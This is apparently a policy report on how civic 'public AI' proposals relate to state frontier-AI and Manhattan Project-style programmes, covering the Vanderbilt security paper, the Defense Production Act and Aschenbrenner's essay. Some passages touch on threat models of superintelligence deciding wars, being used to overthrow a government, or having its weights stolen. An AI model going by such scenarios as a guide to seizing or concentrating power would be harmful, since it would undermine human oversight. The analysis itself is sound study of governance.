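# From public AI to state frontier projects: mission drift in a national-security race

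## Public AI, frontier AI and what would count as drift

Public AI is computing power, data, models or applications that public bodies provide for public purposes. Its advocates want governments to do for artificial intelligence roughly what they once did for roads, post and broadcasting, so that a few companies do not decide who gets the technology and on what terms. Most of the texts that named and defined the idea date from 2023 and 2024. In the same period, other people began asking governments for something much bigger. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme on the lines of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. Such a programme would also be public, in the sense that a government would pay for it and direct it. Whether civic projects turn into security projects is a question of fact, and answering it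 requires clear terms and a fair reading of the civic proposals.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

Engineers describe AI as a stack of layers, each of which depends on those below it. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) identifies four in its white paper on public AI. The lowest is compute, or processing power, which consists of specialised chips (mostly Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs), the software that drives them, and the data centres that connect thousands of them. The second is data, meaning the text, images and records from which a model learns. The third is the model, a neural network with up to hundreds of billions of numerical settings, which training adjusts. The fourth is applications, such as chatbots and translation services, through which people use the model. A government can intervene in one layer and leave the rest alone, which is why proposals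 with the same name differ so much in cost.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so the label keeps moving to newer models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes further, matching or exceeding people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions require this only for most paid work, and the choice of definition matters once a government makes AGI a programme goal. A state frontier project is a programme in which a government owns, directs or commands the building of frontier models or AGI.

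Few organisations can train a frontier model, mainly because of the price of computing. Bertelsmann Stiftung gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which started a training cluster with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and doubled it by the end of the year, at an estimated cost of several billion dollars. The foundation also cites a study of 120 training runs by the research group Epoch AI, in which the computing used grew about fourfold a year. By its count, only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI could afford the data centres for a full stack of their own, and most of the industry bought its chips from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic had to partner with the cloud companies. The three big cloud firms supplied about two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and start-ups in their early rounds paid as much as 80 to 90 per cent of their capital back to the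 same firms. Proprietary data and feedback from millions of users widen the lead further.

The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed for a few weeks in early 2025 to have broken this pattern with a strong model and a very low reported training cost, but that cost covered only the final run. One estimate that the foundation cites puts DeepSeek's whole infrastructure at $1.6 billion and about 50,000 GPUs, which is the scale of a large Western laboratory. DeepSeek did show that a developer with access to a strong model can distil it, training a smaller model to imitate its outputs, at a fraction of the original expense. Capability therefore need not stay concentrated for long, even if computing power is concentrated.

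*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, also cost money to run. Serving a large model to many people takes a steady supply of GPUs and staff to manage them, and research funders pay for little of this. A model that is free to download may therefore be useless to most of the people entitled to use it.

Public computers do not fill the gap, because public and non-commercial computing is, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, minuscule compared with commercial computing. Public supercomputers also have to serve many sciences besides AI, are not optimised for AI training, and are not available for running deployed models. The foundation sees two options for a government. It can spend on data centres at close to the commercial rate, though it would still depend on Nvidia, or it can rent or share computing power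 and concentrate on public models and the applications built on them. Only the first option would equip a state to build frontier models by itself, so a civic proposal's position on compute is a good indication of how far it could drift towards a state frontier project.

### Three civic proposals

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, wrote the earliest of the three main texts, *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), published in *Foreign Policy*. They called for a federal programme to develop widely reusable models, funded and directed by the government, with technical experts inside federal agencies. A public option is a publicly run service, offered alongside private ones, that anyone eligible may use. Any small business, nonprofit or lone entrepreneur could build on the public models. The government would control them, under political oversight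 and with public input on matters such as privacy, carbon emissions and the use of unlicensed data.

Schneier and Sanders argued that governments could afford this, since one training run for a competitive model then took upward of $100 million in computing. They saw no need for the state to own chip plants or cloud data centres. The clusters of 2024 cost many times $100 million. One cluster serves for many runs, but the argument still looks weaker now than it did in 2023, at least if the public model is meant to keep up with the best private ones. Schneier and Sanders did not insist that it keep up. They granted that a public model might be worse and slower to improve, though they doubted it had to be, and thought broad access would make up for any shortfall.

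They argued from international rivalry but made no military argument. China, they wrote, had bet on a handpicked set of giant companies that work as an extension of the state, and the European Union was putting €1 billion a year into AI. They wanted neither model for the United States, but they called the stakes of international competition "compelling". So the first of the civic texts contains an appeal to competition between states as well as complaints about Silicon Valley.

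Schneier and Sanders argue against leaving public AI to nonprofit laboratories because private interests can change without public input. They cite OpenAI, which in effect abandoned its nonprofit origins, and say nobody can be sure that founding intentions will survive market pressure, fickle donors and new leaders. This is a good argument about drift, but it also applies to governments, which have fickle funders and new leaders too. Schneier and Sanders admit that Washington is no perfect guardian of the public interest, and rest their case on the companies being worse.

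Schneier restated the idea the next year in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), with more emphasis on coexistence. A transparent and accountable agency would run federally funded models, which would counterbalance corporate models without replacing them, much as a public health insurer would compete with private insurers. Large corporations could also build on the public models. The government's key decision would be how to train and deploy them, including how to license them for sensitive uses such as policing.

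The Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and policy specialists from bodies such as Metagov, the Aspen Institute and Chatham House, gives the most detailed definition of public AI in its white paper, *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*. The group credits Schneier and Sanders with coining the phrase and defines public AI by three features. Public access means that essential capabilities are available to everyone, free or at cost. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control, from planning through to maintenance. Permanent public goods means stable funding and protection against private owners later restricting access.

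The Network would build at every layer of the stack. Public computing, public datasets, public models and shared standards would lower the cost of entry for small firms and universities. Public utilities, modelled on the BBC and the US Postal Service, would offer the whole stack to consumers in competition with companies like OpenAI. Public money would also pay for services that markets neglect, such as a medical adviser. Much of this was still hypothetical in 2024. The paper listed public computing schemes and public models, including SEA-LION, Singapore's family of open models for South-East Asian languages, but its entry for public AI utilities read "None, Yet".

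The Network is less strict than Schneier and Sanders about who should control public AI. It gives states the leading role and describes state ownership as the traditional way to keep a public good public, but it doubts that state ownership is feasible everywhere. It would also accept philanthropic money, partnerships with companies, or a corporate structure in which representative assemblies hold the power shareholders normally have, provided no funder can capture the result.

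They are ambivalent about frontier models. They mention state-of-the-art public platforms in their conclusion and invoke NASA, CERN and Kennedy's moon speech. Yet most of their examples are modest (local languages, tutoring, weather forecasts), and they complain that the firms rush towards ever more advanced AI without public support. They mention security only in passing. They think countries that invest in "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under their own control, can aim at more than protection from foreign threats, and an appendix lists security as one of several reasons why countries build public infrastructure.

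The Network's safeguards are all aimed at companies. It predicts that private providers will borrow the language of public AI while remaining gatekeepers, and it wrote the three features partly to expose that, but it gives no comparable warning about defence ministries. The access rule would catch the clearest case, since a classified model is not available to everyone at cost. But a ministry could easily meet the funding rule, and could claim to meet the accountability rule through an elected government. One of the Network's precedents also moved in the opposite direction, from military to civilian control, since the Pentagon's research agency paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and civilians inherited it.

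Mozilla, the nonprofit-backed maker of the Firefox browser, published *Public AI: Making AI Work for Everyone, By Everyone*, by Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman, on 30 September 2024. The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* overview describes an ecosystem of initiatives that promote public goods, public orientation and public use. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains public goods as open resources at every layer from computing power to tools, public orientation as attention to communities that the market overlooks, and public use as priority for applications in the public interest.

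Government has a smaller role in Mozilla's proposal than in the other two. *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), the post that launched the paper, calls for developers to build open-source models that can compete with private ones, policymakers to support data, tools and training, and the public to contribute data and use the products. Mozilla promised to expand Common Voice, its multilingual collection of recorded speech. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Mozilla also wanted public funding for open infrastructure and research, antitrust action, financial incentives for public AI, and protection for workers. Nobody is in charge of the whole effort, and anyone may use what it produces. The post more or less openly concedes the frontier to private developers, since it describes private innovation as often pushing the frontier forward and public alternatives as making the results more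 accessible. The funding gap explains this concession, as nonprofit laboratories had put together nearly $1 billion for open-source AI while hundreds of billions were going into private AI.

Mozilla's launch post contains no security argument, but it links to a paper that makes a national-security case for public AI. Mozilla's partner, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), released that paper on the same day, as the Economic Security Project's *New Research Offers Blueprint to Build Public AI* (2024) announced. The paper defines public AI as public provision at the layers of the stack plus utility-style regulation of private AI firms. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir's *Policy 101*, a primer concerned with accountability and access, repeats that definition word for word. The civic and security advocates evidently read each other and shared platforms.

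Influence could run both ways, as when a civic organisation tried to make a programme with security in its name more open. In November 2024 the US Department of Energy was asking for comments on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). Mozilla (2024) replied that the department should lead on public AI by making the programme "public" by default, and listed economic security among the benefits of open source.

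### Four routes of drift

Mission drift is a change in a public programme's purpose from the one for which its founders proposed or established it. It can happen in several ways, which leave different evidence.

- **Conversion**: someone turns an existing body to a new purpose. Ministers hand a computer that they bought for universities to a weapons laboratory.
- **Layering**: someone adds a new purpose beside the old one. The universities keep their hours, and a classified programme moves in next to them.
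- **Crowding out**: a separate security programme takes money, staff or attention that the civic one would have had.
- **Change of argument**: the proposal stays much the same, but its advocates now justify it by national security instead of access and accountability.

Conversion and layering come from research on how institutions change without anyone abolishing them. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen set out these categories in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen refined them in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). Their categories also include drift, but not crowding out or change of argument. They use "drift" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean that rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world around them does. A minimum wage drifts in this sense when prices rise and the legislature leaves the figure alone.

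The narrow kind of drift threatens public AI too. If the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, a public machine that can barely train one today will have a sixteenth of the necessary power in two years, even if nobody changes its statute or mission. Its managers would then have a reason to seek much larger budgets, and appealing to security tends to help secure them. This is a guess about motive that needs evidence in each case.

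The routes also differ in how clearly they count as drift. Conversion counts on any reading. Layering counts only if the new purpose leaves less room for the old one. Crowding out fits the definition somewhat less well, because the civic body keeps its purpose and loses only its means, though the effect on a researcher without computing time is the same. A change of argument is the weakest evidence, because people who want a public computer will give whatever reason appeals to their audience. If the access rules stay the same, the programme has not drifted. The change matters if the new reason later appears in those rules.

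### Four questions for every case

To tell these things apart, one can put the same four questions to any programme:

1. What purpose does the founding text state?
2. Who may use the resource?
3. To whom does it answer, and what must it publish?
4. Does it train frontier models?

Suppose a science ministry buys a shared research computer under a law meant to widen access to computing. Any academic may apply for time, a board reports to the legislature and publishes who got what, and users train small models far from the frontier. A state frontier project modelled on the Manhattan Project would instead aim to reach AGI before a rival. Only cleared staff and contractors could use its computers, which would be for training frontier models. It would report to the head of government and perhaps a closed committee, and publish almost nothing. Both could run on identical chips in the same building,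 so an outsider cannot tell from a budget line for "AI supercomputing" which one a government has bought.

The answer to the last question is not enough to show whether a project has drifted. If the federal programme that Schneier and Sanders wanted had produced a model as good as the best private ones, it would have been a state frontier project by the definition above, but still an entirely civic one. Drift would show in the answers to the other questions, if the project's purpose changed or it closed to the public.

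Evidence against drift would include later statutes, budgets and calls for applications that keep the purpose in the founding text, outside researchers getting about the same share of time as at the start, and a body that still reports to the same overseers and publishes the same things. Where a security programme has grown up nearby, the evidence would be a civic budget that has kept to its earlier path, or has fallen for a reason that can be documented. Where a state frontier project exists, it would be that the project's money, staff and legal authority come from outside the civic programme. A body whose founding text already gave security as a purpose cannot have drifted into it, however military it looks today. When a programme publishes nothing, an unbroken public record proves little, and outsiders do not know whether it has drifted.

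## An argument for public AI from national security

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, the paper that Mozilla's launch post linked to, argues for public AI almost entirely on security grounds. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal wrote it, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published it in late September 2024. Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Accelerator, had written for years about monopoly and public options. Pascal had made national security and domestic policy in the US government for over a decade, including seven years at the White House.

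Sitaraman and Pascal were answering Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had written in the *Washington Post* that July that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian states would. They took him to imply that companies like his protected the West against China, so any restraint on them would help Beijing. They agree that the United States has to stay at the cutting edge, but doubt that relying on a few lightly regulated firms is the way to do it.

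### What they propose

Their definition of public AI has two halves. In the first, the government would own and run parts of the AI stack alongside private ones. It would build more data centres, train and host models on its own computers, and organise its data for security and public-interest uses. They put the most emphasis on the government hiring many AI specialists. They argue that an agency that contracts everything out loses the ability to judge what it is buying.

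The second half is regulation of the private industry, using three tools from the American law of railways and other utilities. Structural separation, which once stopped railways from owning coal companies, would keep chip makers, cloud providers and model developers under separate ownership. Non-discrimination rules would require each of them to serve all customers on equal terms. Limits on foreign ownership would apply to any layer of the industry that matters for security. Sitaraman and Pascal count this regulation as security policy too, because a government with more suppliers to choose from gets better terms.

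They name three existing federal efforts as early steps in the right direction. One is the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives academics computing time. They say it is not truly public because it depends on what companies contribute. Another is the Energy Department's FASST programme, for which the President had requested $455 million. The third is a Pentagon platform for building military AI models, which opened in March 2021. They object that private contractors and private clouds run it, but not that only the military can use it. Under the Public AI Network's definition, which requires access for everyone, such a platform would not count as public AI.

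### Why public capacity would make the country safer

Sitaraman and Pascal mainly argue that a public AI stack would make the government less dependent on private companies. Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's army relied on, and he acknowledged withholding service to stop a Ukrainian attack. Sitaraman and Pascal ask whether one person should be able to undercut American policy in a war. They describe a milder form of the problem in ordinary contracting, where a sole supplier can raise its prices because the customer cannot leave. They also warn that a contractor might withhold a critical service over a political disagreement. With its own stack, the government could do the work itself, which would push private bidders to keep their prices down.

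They make two further arguments that are closer to those in the civic texts. The first is that companies under-invest in work that earns no return, such as improving veterans' benefits, while public teams would not have to make a profit from it. The second is that AI that respects rights would strengthen American democracy and make the American model more attractive abroad. The authors admit that the US government has a record of abuse, from spying on civil rights leaders to bulk data collection, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI.

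The last and most far-reaching argument appears under the heading "The Public Role in High-Risk Activities". The heads of the leading laboratories have warned of catastrophic risks, and private firms spend too little on safety research because its benefits go to everyone. If the government takes the warnings seriously, it should do this research at the frontier, which requires computing capacity on which public employees and outside nonprofit researchers can "build frontier models and conduct safety testing". If a superintelligence ever appears, Sitaraman and Pascal would rather have public-sector developers and national security professionals encounter it first, probably in a closed, classified facility. They reason that companies are under pressure to release products early, and that the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and secrets.

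Sitaraman and Pascal also dispute the claim that America needs its corporate giants to beat China. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, had said that breaking up American technology companies would let Chinese ones dominate. They argue that this claim assumes that monopolies innovate better than a regulated, competitive market and that American companies act in the national interest. Against the first assumption, they note that Bell Labs, which defenders of the giants cite, was funded by the regulated profits of AT&T, a heavily regulated telephone monopoly. They doubt the second because most of the companies operate in China, manufacture there or have tried to enter its market, and because American investors in TikTok's owner lobbied Washington against a ban.

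The reply on Bell Labs is good, but it supports only the regulatory half of the programme. The state regulated AT&T but did not own it, so the case doesn't show whether a government can run a cloud service.

The authors answer critics who call a public stack too expensive, too slow and redundant by arguing that it would complement private investment. They cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine programme. All but the internet were crash programmes with a single goal, and the Manhattan Project was secret, so they are weak evidence that a government can run an open computing service year after year. The authors also don't estimate what the public stack would cost.

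### The four questions

This text includes security in its stated purpose from the first page, so a programme founded on it could not drift into that purpose later. The argument has changed from that of Schneier and Sanders, who wanted a federal model that any small business or nonprofit could build on.

The terms of access have changed along with the rationale for public AI. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a public option would do good even if it were "limited to public uses, and not commercially available", because the government could still bring work in-house. Their proposal keeps access for nonprofit researchers, at least for safety work, but no longer guarantees it to individual entrepreneurs.

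The programme would answer to Congress, the courts and the press, as well as to the proposed independent overseers. The proposal includes no requirement to publish who uses the computers or for what, and a classified facility would make such a requirement hard to meet.

The paper does call for government frontier models, which count as a state frontier project by the definition used here, though one for safety research. It does not call for AGI, which it mentions only as something the companies are pursuing despite their own warnings. A reader who wanted a government race to AGI could still borrow much of the paper, including a public frontier capability, classified handling of the most powerful systems, and the Manhattan Project as a precedent.

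### Lockwood's objections and the record since

Glenn Lockwood annotated the paper line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI* in October 2024. He had worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before moving into the AI infrastructure business. His tone is openly irritated, though he admits that he is neither an AI expert nor a policy specialist.

Lockwood's main complaint was about talent. Sitaraman and Pascal had hoped for "a more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood replied that no such staff exists in AI. He argued that to compete, the government would have to pay some employees more than the President earns, and they would still be working in a slow organisation that cannot easily remove poor performers.

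The evidence since then is indirect. The Pentagon has about the largest budget and the strongest sense of mission in Washington, yet it buys its frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), staff use a special version of ChatGPT on a platform called GenAI.mil, which keeps their data in its own environment and out of OpenAI's training. Lockwood would have predicted that the Pentagon would buy its models, but the purchase does not show that pay was the reason.

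Lockwood thought that training frontier models in parallel with industry made no sense because it was "really expensive, even by government standards". He pointed out that most of the money goes into infrastructure and models, not into the socially useful applications that the paper describes. Those costs have grown since. He also rejected the narrower case for a public capability for AI safety research. He argued that to build models it could inspect deeply, the government would have to compete directly with the largest AI companies, which was "not tractable, full stop", and that it should instead build trust with them through partnership. His objection is strongest if safety research needs frontier models, as Sitaraman and Pascal suppose, because work on smaller models would cost far less.

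**Speed.** Lockwood wrote that governments work by consensus and that Congress sometimes passes no budget. He asked what would then happen to a data centre full of GPUs, which loses money every day it stands idle. He said he would love to see a leading government supercomputer finish training a trillion-parameter model, instead of running only a few steps for a paper.

His worry about budgets has held up well. The government shut down in autumn 2025, which made new awards unlikely for a time, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. The current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) calls another partial shutdown possible. The government can still be a quick buyer, though. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon began using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial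 release.

Lockwood accused the paper of ignoring partnership between government and industry. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already provide public supercomputers through contractors. The contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and firms like IBM and HPE build the machines. Much of the software for training AI is open source, so the government can contribute to it. He also asked why people in the industry were working 60-hour weeks if it had so little competition, and what would stop companies from moving abroad to escape utility-style rules. Nobody has tested whether companies would leave, since a later paper from the Accelerator still describes the cloud sector as unregulated, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Analysis Outlines Solutions to Fix Lack of Competition*.

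He doubted the paper's warning that a contractor might withhold critical services over a disagreement with the government. "When has a major tech firm ever done this?" he asked, adding that he meant the question sincerely. Google's 2018 departure from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, was already a partial answer. Google left after a revolt among its engineers, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports.

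Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a military contract that ruled out their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not give up its two restrictions. The administration then designated it a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products, and the company went to court.

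This differed somewhat from what Sitaraman and Pascal had feared, since the government ended the relationship after the company refused new terms. Still, the dependence they described was real. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called Claude the only frontier AI tool then available in classified settings, and the military was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran.

Accounts differ on how badly the Pentagon was locked in. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that rivals might need months to come close to Claude for warfare. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in Breaking Defense (2026) that he expected minimal disruption because the workflows were so similar. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that his colleague Cameron Stanley said it would take more than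 a month just to start the transition. Both officials were defending a decision already made, so Stanley's admission probably counts for more than Michael's reassurance. Either way, substitutes existed, which supports Lockwood's view of the competition, at least for the model layer.

The Pentagon's remedy was to sign more companies. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight had agreed to deploy their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Four of these are the dominant chip maker and the three big cloud providers, whose market power had worried Sitaraman and Pascal. The military now depends less on any one laboratory, but as much as before on the companies that supply chips and cloud services.

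The dispute also raises a difficulty for the paper. Many civic advocates would endorse Anthropic's two restrictions. If the Pentagon had owned the model, no supplier could have refused, and the only remaining checks would have been the oversight bodies that the paper calls for but does not design.

### A public cloud under a defence statute

About two days after the security paper, the Accelerator published a companion piece on how a president could get started without Congress. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes using a 1950 Korean War law that gives the President broad power to secure supplies for national defence.

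Title III of the Act allows the President to buy an industrial resource or critical technology "for Government use or resale". The legal definition of national defence is broad and, as quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, which Congress added in 2003. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Accelerator, argues that GPUs and cloud computing fit easily within these terms, and notes that Ronald Reagan used the Act for research on machine intelligence in the 1980s.

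Before buying the chips, the President must formally find that they are essential to national defence, that the market would not otherwise supply enough, and that a purchase is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. Congress must approve any action above $50 million. The President can waive both requirements in a national emergency, or after finding that a shortage would "severely impair national defense capability". According to Dodge, presidents often do so. Title III purchases can also bypass the usual procurement rules.

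Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require suppliers to fill its defence orders before anyone else's. The Biden administration used this power for baby formula in 2022. Dodge concedes that using it to get scarce chips could deprive important private users of them.

The money comes from a dedicated fund, which may not hold more than $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriation. Dodge puts the price of an Nvidia H100, then a leading chip, at up to $30,000. At that price, $750 million would buy 25,000 chips, a quarter of what xAI put into its first cluster in 2024, with nothing left for buildings or power. The $50 million that can be spent without approval would buy fewer than 1,700. Either number of chips would make a useful research computer but would not train a frontier model, so the Act alone could not turn a civic cloud into a state frontier project.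 Dodge wants Congress to raise both limits.

He names the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and the government's cybersecurity agency as plausible hosts, and suggests that the President could instead expand the research pilot. He does not discuss whether lending computing time to outside academics would count as "Government use".

A civic cloud founded this way would have a national-defence finding as its founding text, but it need not be military. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stresses that the Defense Production Act is not limited to military equipment and could have substantial uses in AI. Dodge's *Economic Security Is National Security* makes the historical argument, treating the Act as a relic of an era when policymakers pursued economic and national security together. Others would like to narrow the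 Act, including Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, who argued in 2025 that without a targeted plan it could become one more programme that benefits particular companies without strengthening the defence industry.

The greater risk is that the next president can use the Act's breadth for something else. Dodge also justified his plan on the grounds that the Act's findings favour renewable energy, which AI could help to expand. The Biden administration had used the Act to support heat pumps with $250 million, according to the engineering magazine ENR. In April 2026, Donald Trump issued determinations under it for natural gas and coal, among other things, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* describes. Congress had not changed the Act's purposes, but its use had reversed, and by then Dodge had co-written an article titled *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to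 Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026).

The Act can also move control to the Pentagon, even for civilian goods. On 22 October 2026 Trump declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defence. He waived the requirements of Title III and gave the purchasing power to the Secretary of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Secretary, according to *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin.

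The Act also has an expiry date. Congress let most of it lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone explains, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts. The government would keep any computer it had already bought, but it would lose its place in the queue for chips, which go out of date quickly.

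Finally, the government can use the same law, the Defense Production Act, to put pressure on private laboratories. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic "tailor its model to the military's needs", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought that the legality depended on what the government demanded. The administration apparently dropped the idea within days. Had it gone ahead, the government would have been directing changes to a frontier model, which is closer to a state frontier project than anything Dodge proposed. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) that using the Act this way would shatter the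 bipartisan support for it. A public cloud that relied on the Act would also have been vulnerable to that dispute.

### Two readings

On one reading, the security argument is a way to win votes. A legislator who would never fund a public rival to Microsoft might well pay to free the army from the whims of one billionaire. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's other work supports this reading. It also proposes antimonopoly rules for AI and a federal service of AI specialists, mainly as ways to curb concentration and build public capacity. Security looks like one argument among several for a programme the Accelerator wanted anyway.

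If that was the strategy, it has produced little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists notable recent uses of the Defense Production Act, including COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and minerals, but not a public cloud.

On the other reading, arguing from security ends up letting the security agencies decide what the programme is for. The Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 fits this reading better. It accepted the warning about dependence on one supplier, and eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes Stanley as saying that it was moving several models into "government-owned environments". It did this for itself, with private models and no access for outsiders. This is neither conversion nor layering, because nobody has yet built a public cloud that the Pentagon could take over.

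The two proposals would not do much to prevent it either. Both let whoever runs the programme decide who gets access. Dodge expects his cloud to "initially be primarily for government use" and thinks it could grow into a full public option, open to citizen researchers, but he sets no date for that and no rule that would make it happen.

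## The 2024 calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, and what followed

Sitaraman and Pascal cited the Manhattan Project as one of several precedents for a public AI stack. In that project, the US Army built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, with private contractors doing much of the work. Between June and November 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, a group of Donald Trump's allies and a commission that advises Congress each predicted or proposed a similar project for AI.

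### Why Aschenbrenner expects a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that forecasts AGI by about 2027. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts that the United States will have some form of state AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this as a description of what Washington will do, but most of the chapter argues that Washington would be right to do it.

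Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans, would follow soon after AGI, because a hundred million AGIs would do AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year. He argues that superintelligent systems could design new weapons, that a lead of a few months might decide a war, and that the existing American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Anyone who accepts these premises has to ask who should be in charge of superintelligence, and he thinks a start-up is unfit for the job.

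His first worry is who would control superintelligence. He asks the reader to imagine Elon Musk with the final say over the nuclear arsenal, and thinks it plausible that the head of a private laboratory could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. He does not trust the laboratories' own safeguards, because their special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have a much longer record of restraining the people who control armies. Schneier and Sanders had also used OpenAI as a warning against relying on private good intentions, but they concluded that the public needed a model anyone could build on.

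He thinks the threat of espionage alone justifies a government project. He expects China to steal both the laboratories' algorithms and their model weights, which amount to a copy of the model. A private company probably can't keep out a determined state. Protecting them would require the intelligence agencies, with harsh vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centres, and researchers working in a SCIF, a secure facility for classified material.

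He also doubts that competing companies would slow down when they should. A country that was ahead could use some of its lead to make its systems safe, but only if all its laboratories paused together. He rejects regulation as too slow because he expects the decisive year to resemble a war, with officials making decisions every week on bad information. Finally, he wants the government to assemble a coalition of democracies, modeled on the secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt on nuclear weapons. The coalition would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI if they gave up their own projects.

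Aschenbrenner allows that the government might nationalise the AI laboratories outright, but he expects a smoother arrangement. The laboratories might deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He thinks they would merge "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks. He also expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Private shareholders could keep their shares under most of these arrangements, but the government would direct the work, which makes it a state frontier project by this report's definition.

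Aschenbrenner expects the public to benefit later, when the danger has passed and AI companies pursue civilian uses, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also sees a role for open-source models that trail the leaders by a couple of years.

At the start of the chapter, he dismisses the civic proposals of licensing, safety standards and "a public cloud with a few hundred million in compute for academics" as well-intentioned but a "category error". He names no programme, but the public cloud fits the kind of shared research computer that American academics were already asking Congress to fund.

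Aschenbrenner models the timing of the Project on the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb followed a similar course. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941. For AI, Aschenbrenner expects startling gains by 2025 or 2026, then a frightening demonstration, such as a system that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, the Project to be running by 2028 at the latest, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

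### How well the argument holds

Trent Kannegieter replied in Lawfare that the essay's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny (Kannegieter, 2024). Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that Aschenbrenner invests in AI and so has a financial interest in being believed.

Aschenbrenner's reasons for government control also conflict. His argument about command relies on Congress, the courts and public norms to restrain whoever holds superintelligence, but his argument about espionage requires extreme secrecy, which weakens those restraints. He concedes in a footnote that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate confirm key officials this time, which would help, but senators could not judge work kept secret from them.

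The espionage argument also supports less than he concludes from it. A government can impose clearances and guard buildings at a defence contractor without merging it with its rivals, as in his Boeing comparison. The forecast covers everything from ordinary defence contracting to nationalisation, so it would be easy to declare it fulfilled. A fair test would be whether the leading laboratories have merged or moved their core research under government direction.

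In a LessWrong thread titled *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a contributor who works at an AI start-up argued that the atomic bomb is a poor guide to military technology in general. The contributor asked which hard step in building AGI the United States could stop China from reproducing. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, is a bad candidate, because a few engineers at the contributor's firm built a good version in a few months. Chips and enormous clusters are harder to copy. But a government can restrict chip exports without running a laboratory, so even a serious race doesn't make a Manhattan Project for AI inevitable.

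### A draft order from Trump's allies

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Trump, then a candidate, had drafted an executive order on AI. The draft called for a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, a review of burdensome regulations, and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure them against foreign adversaries.

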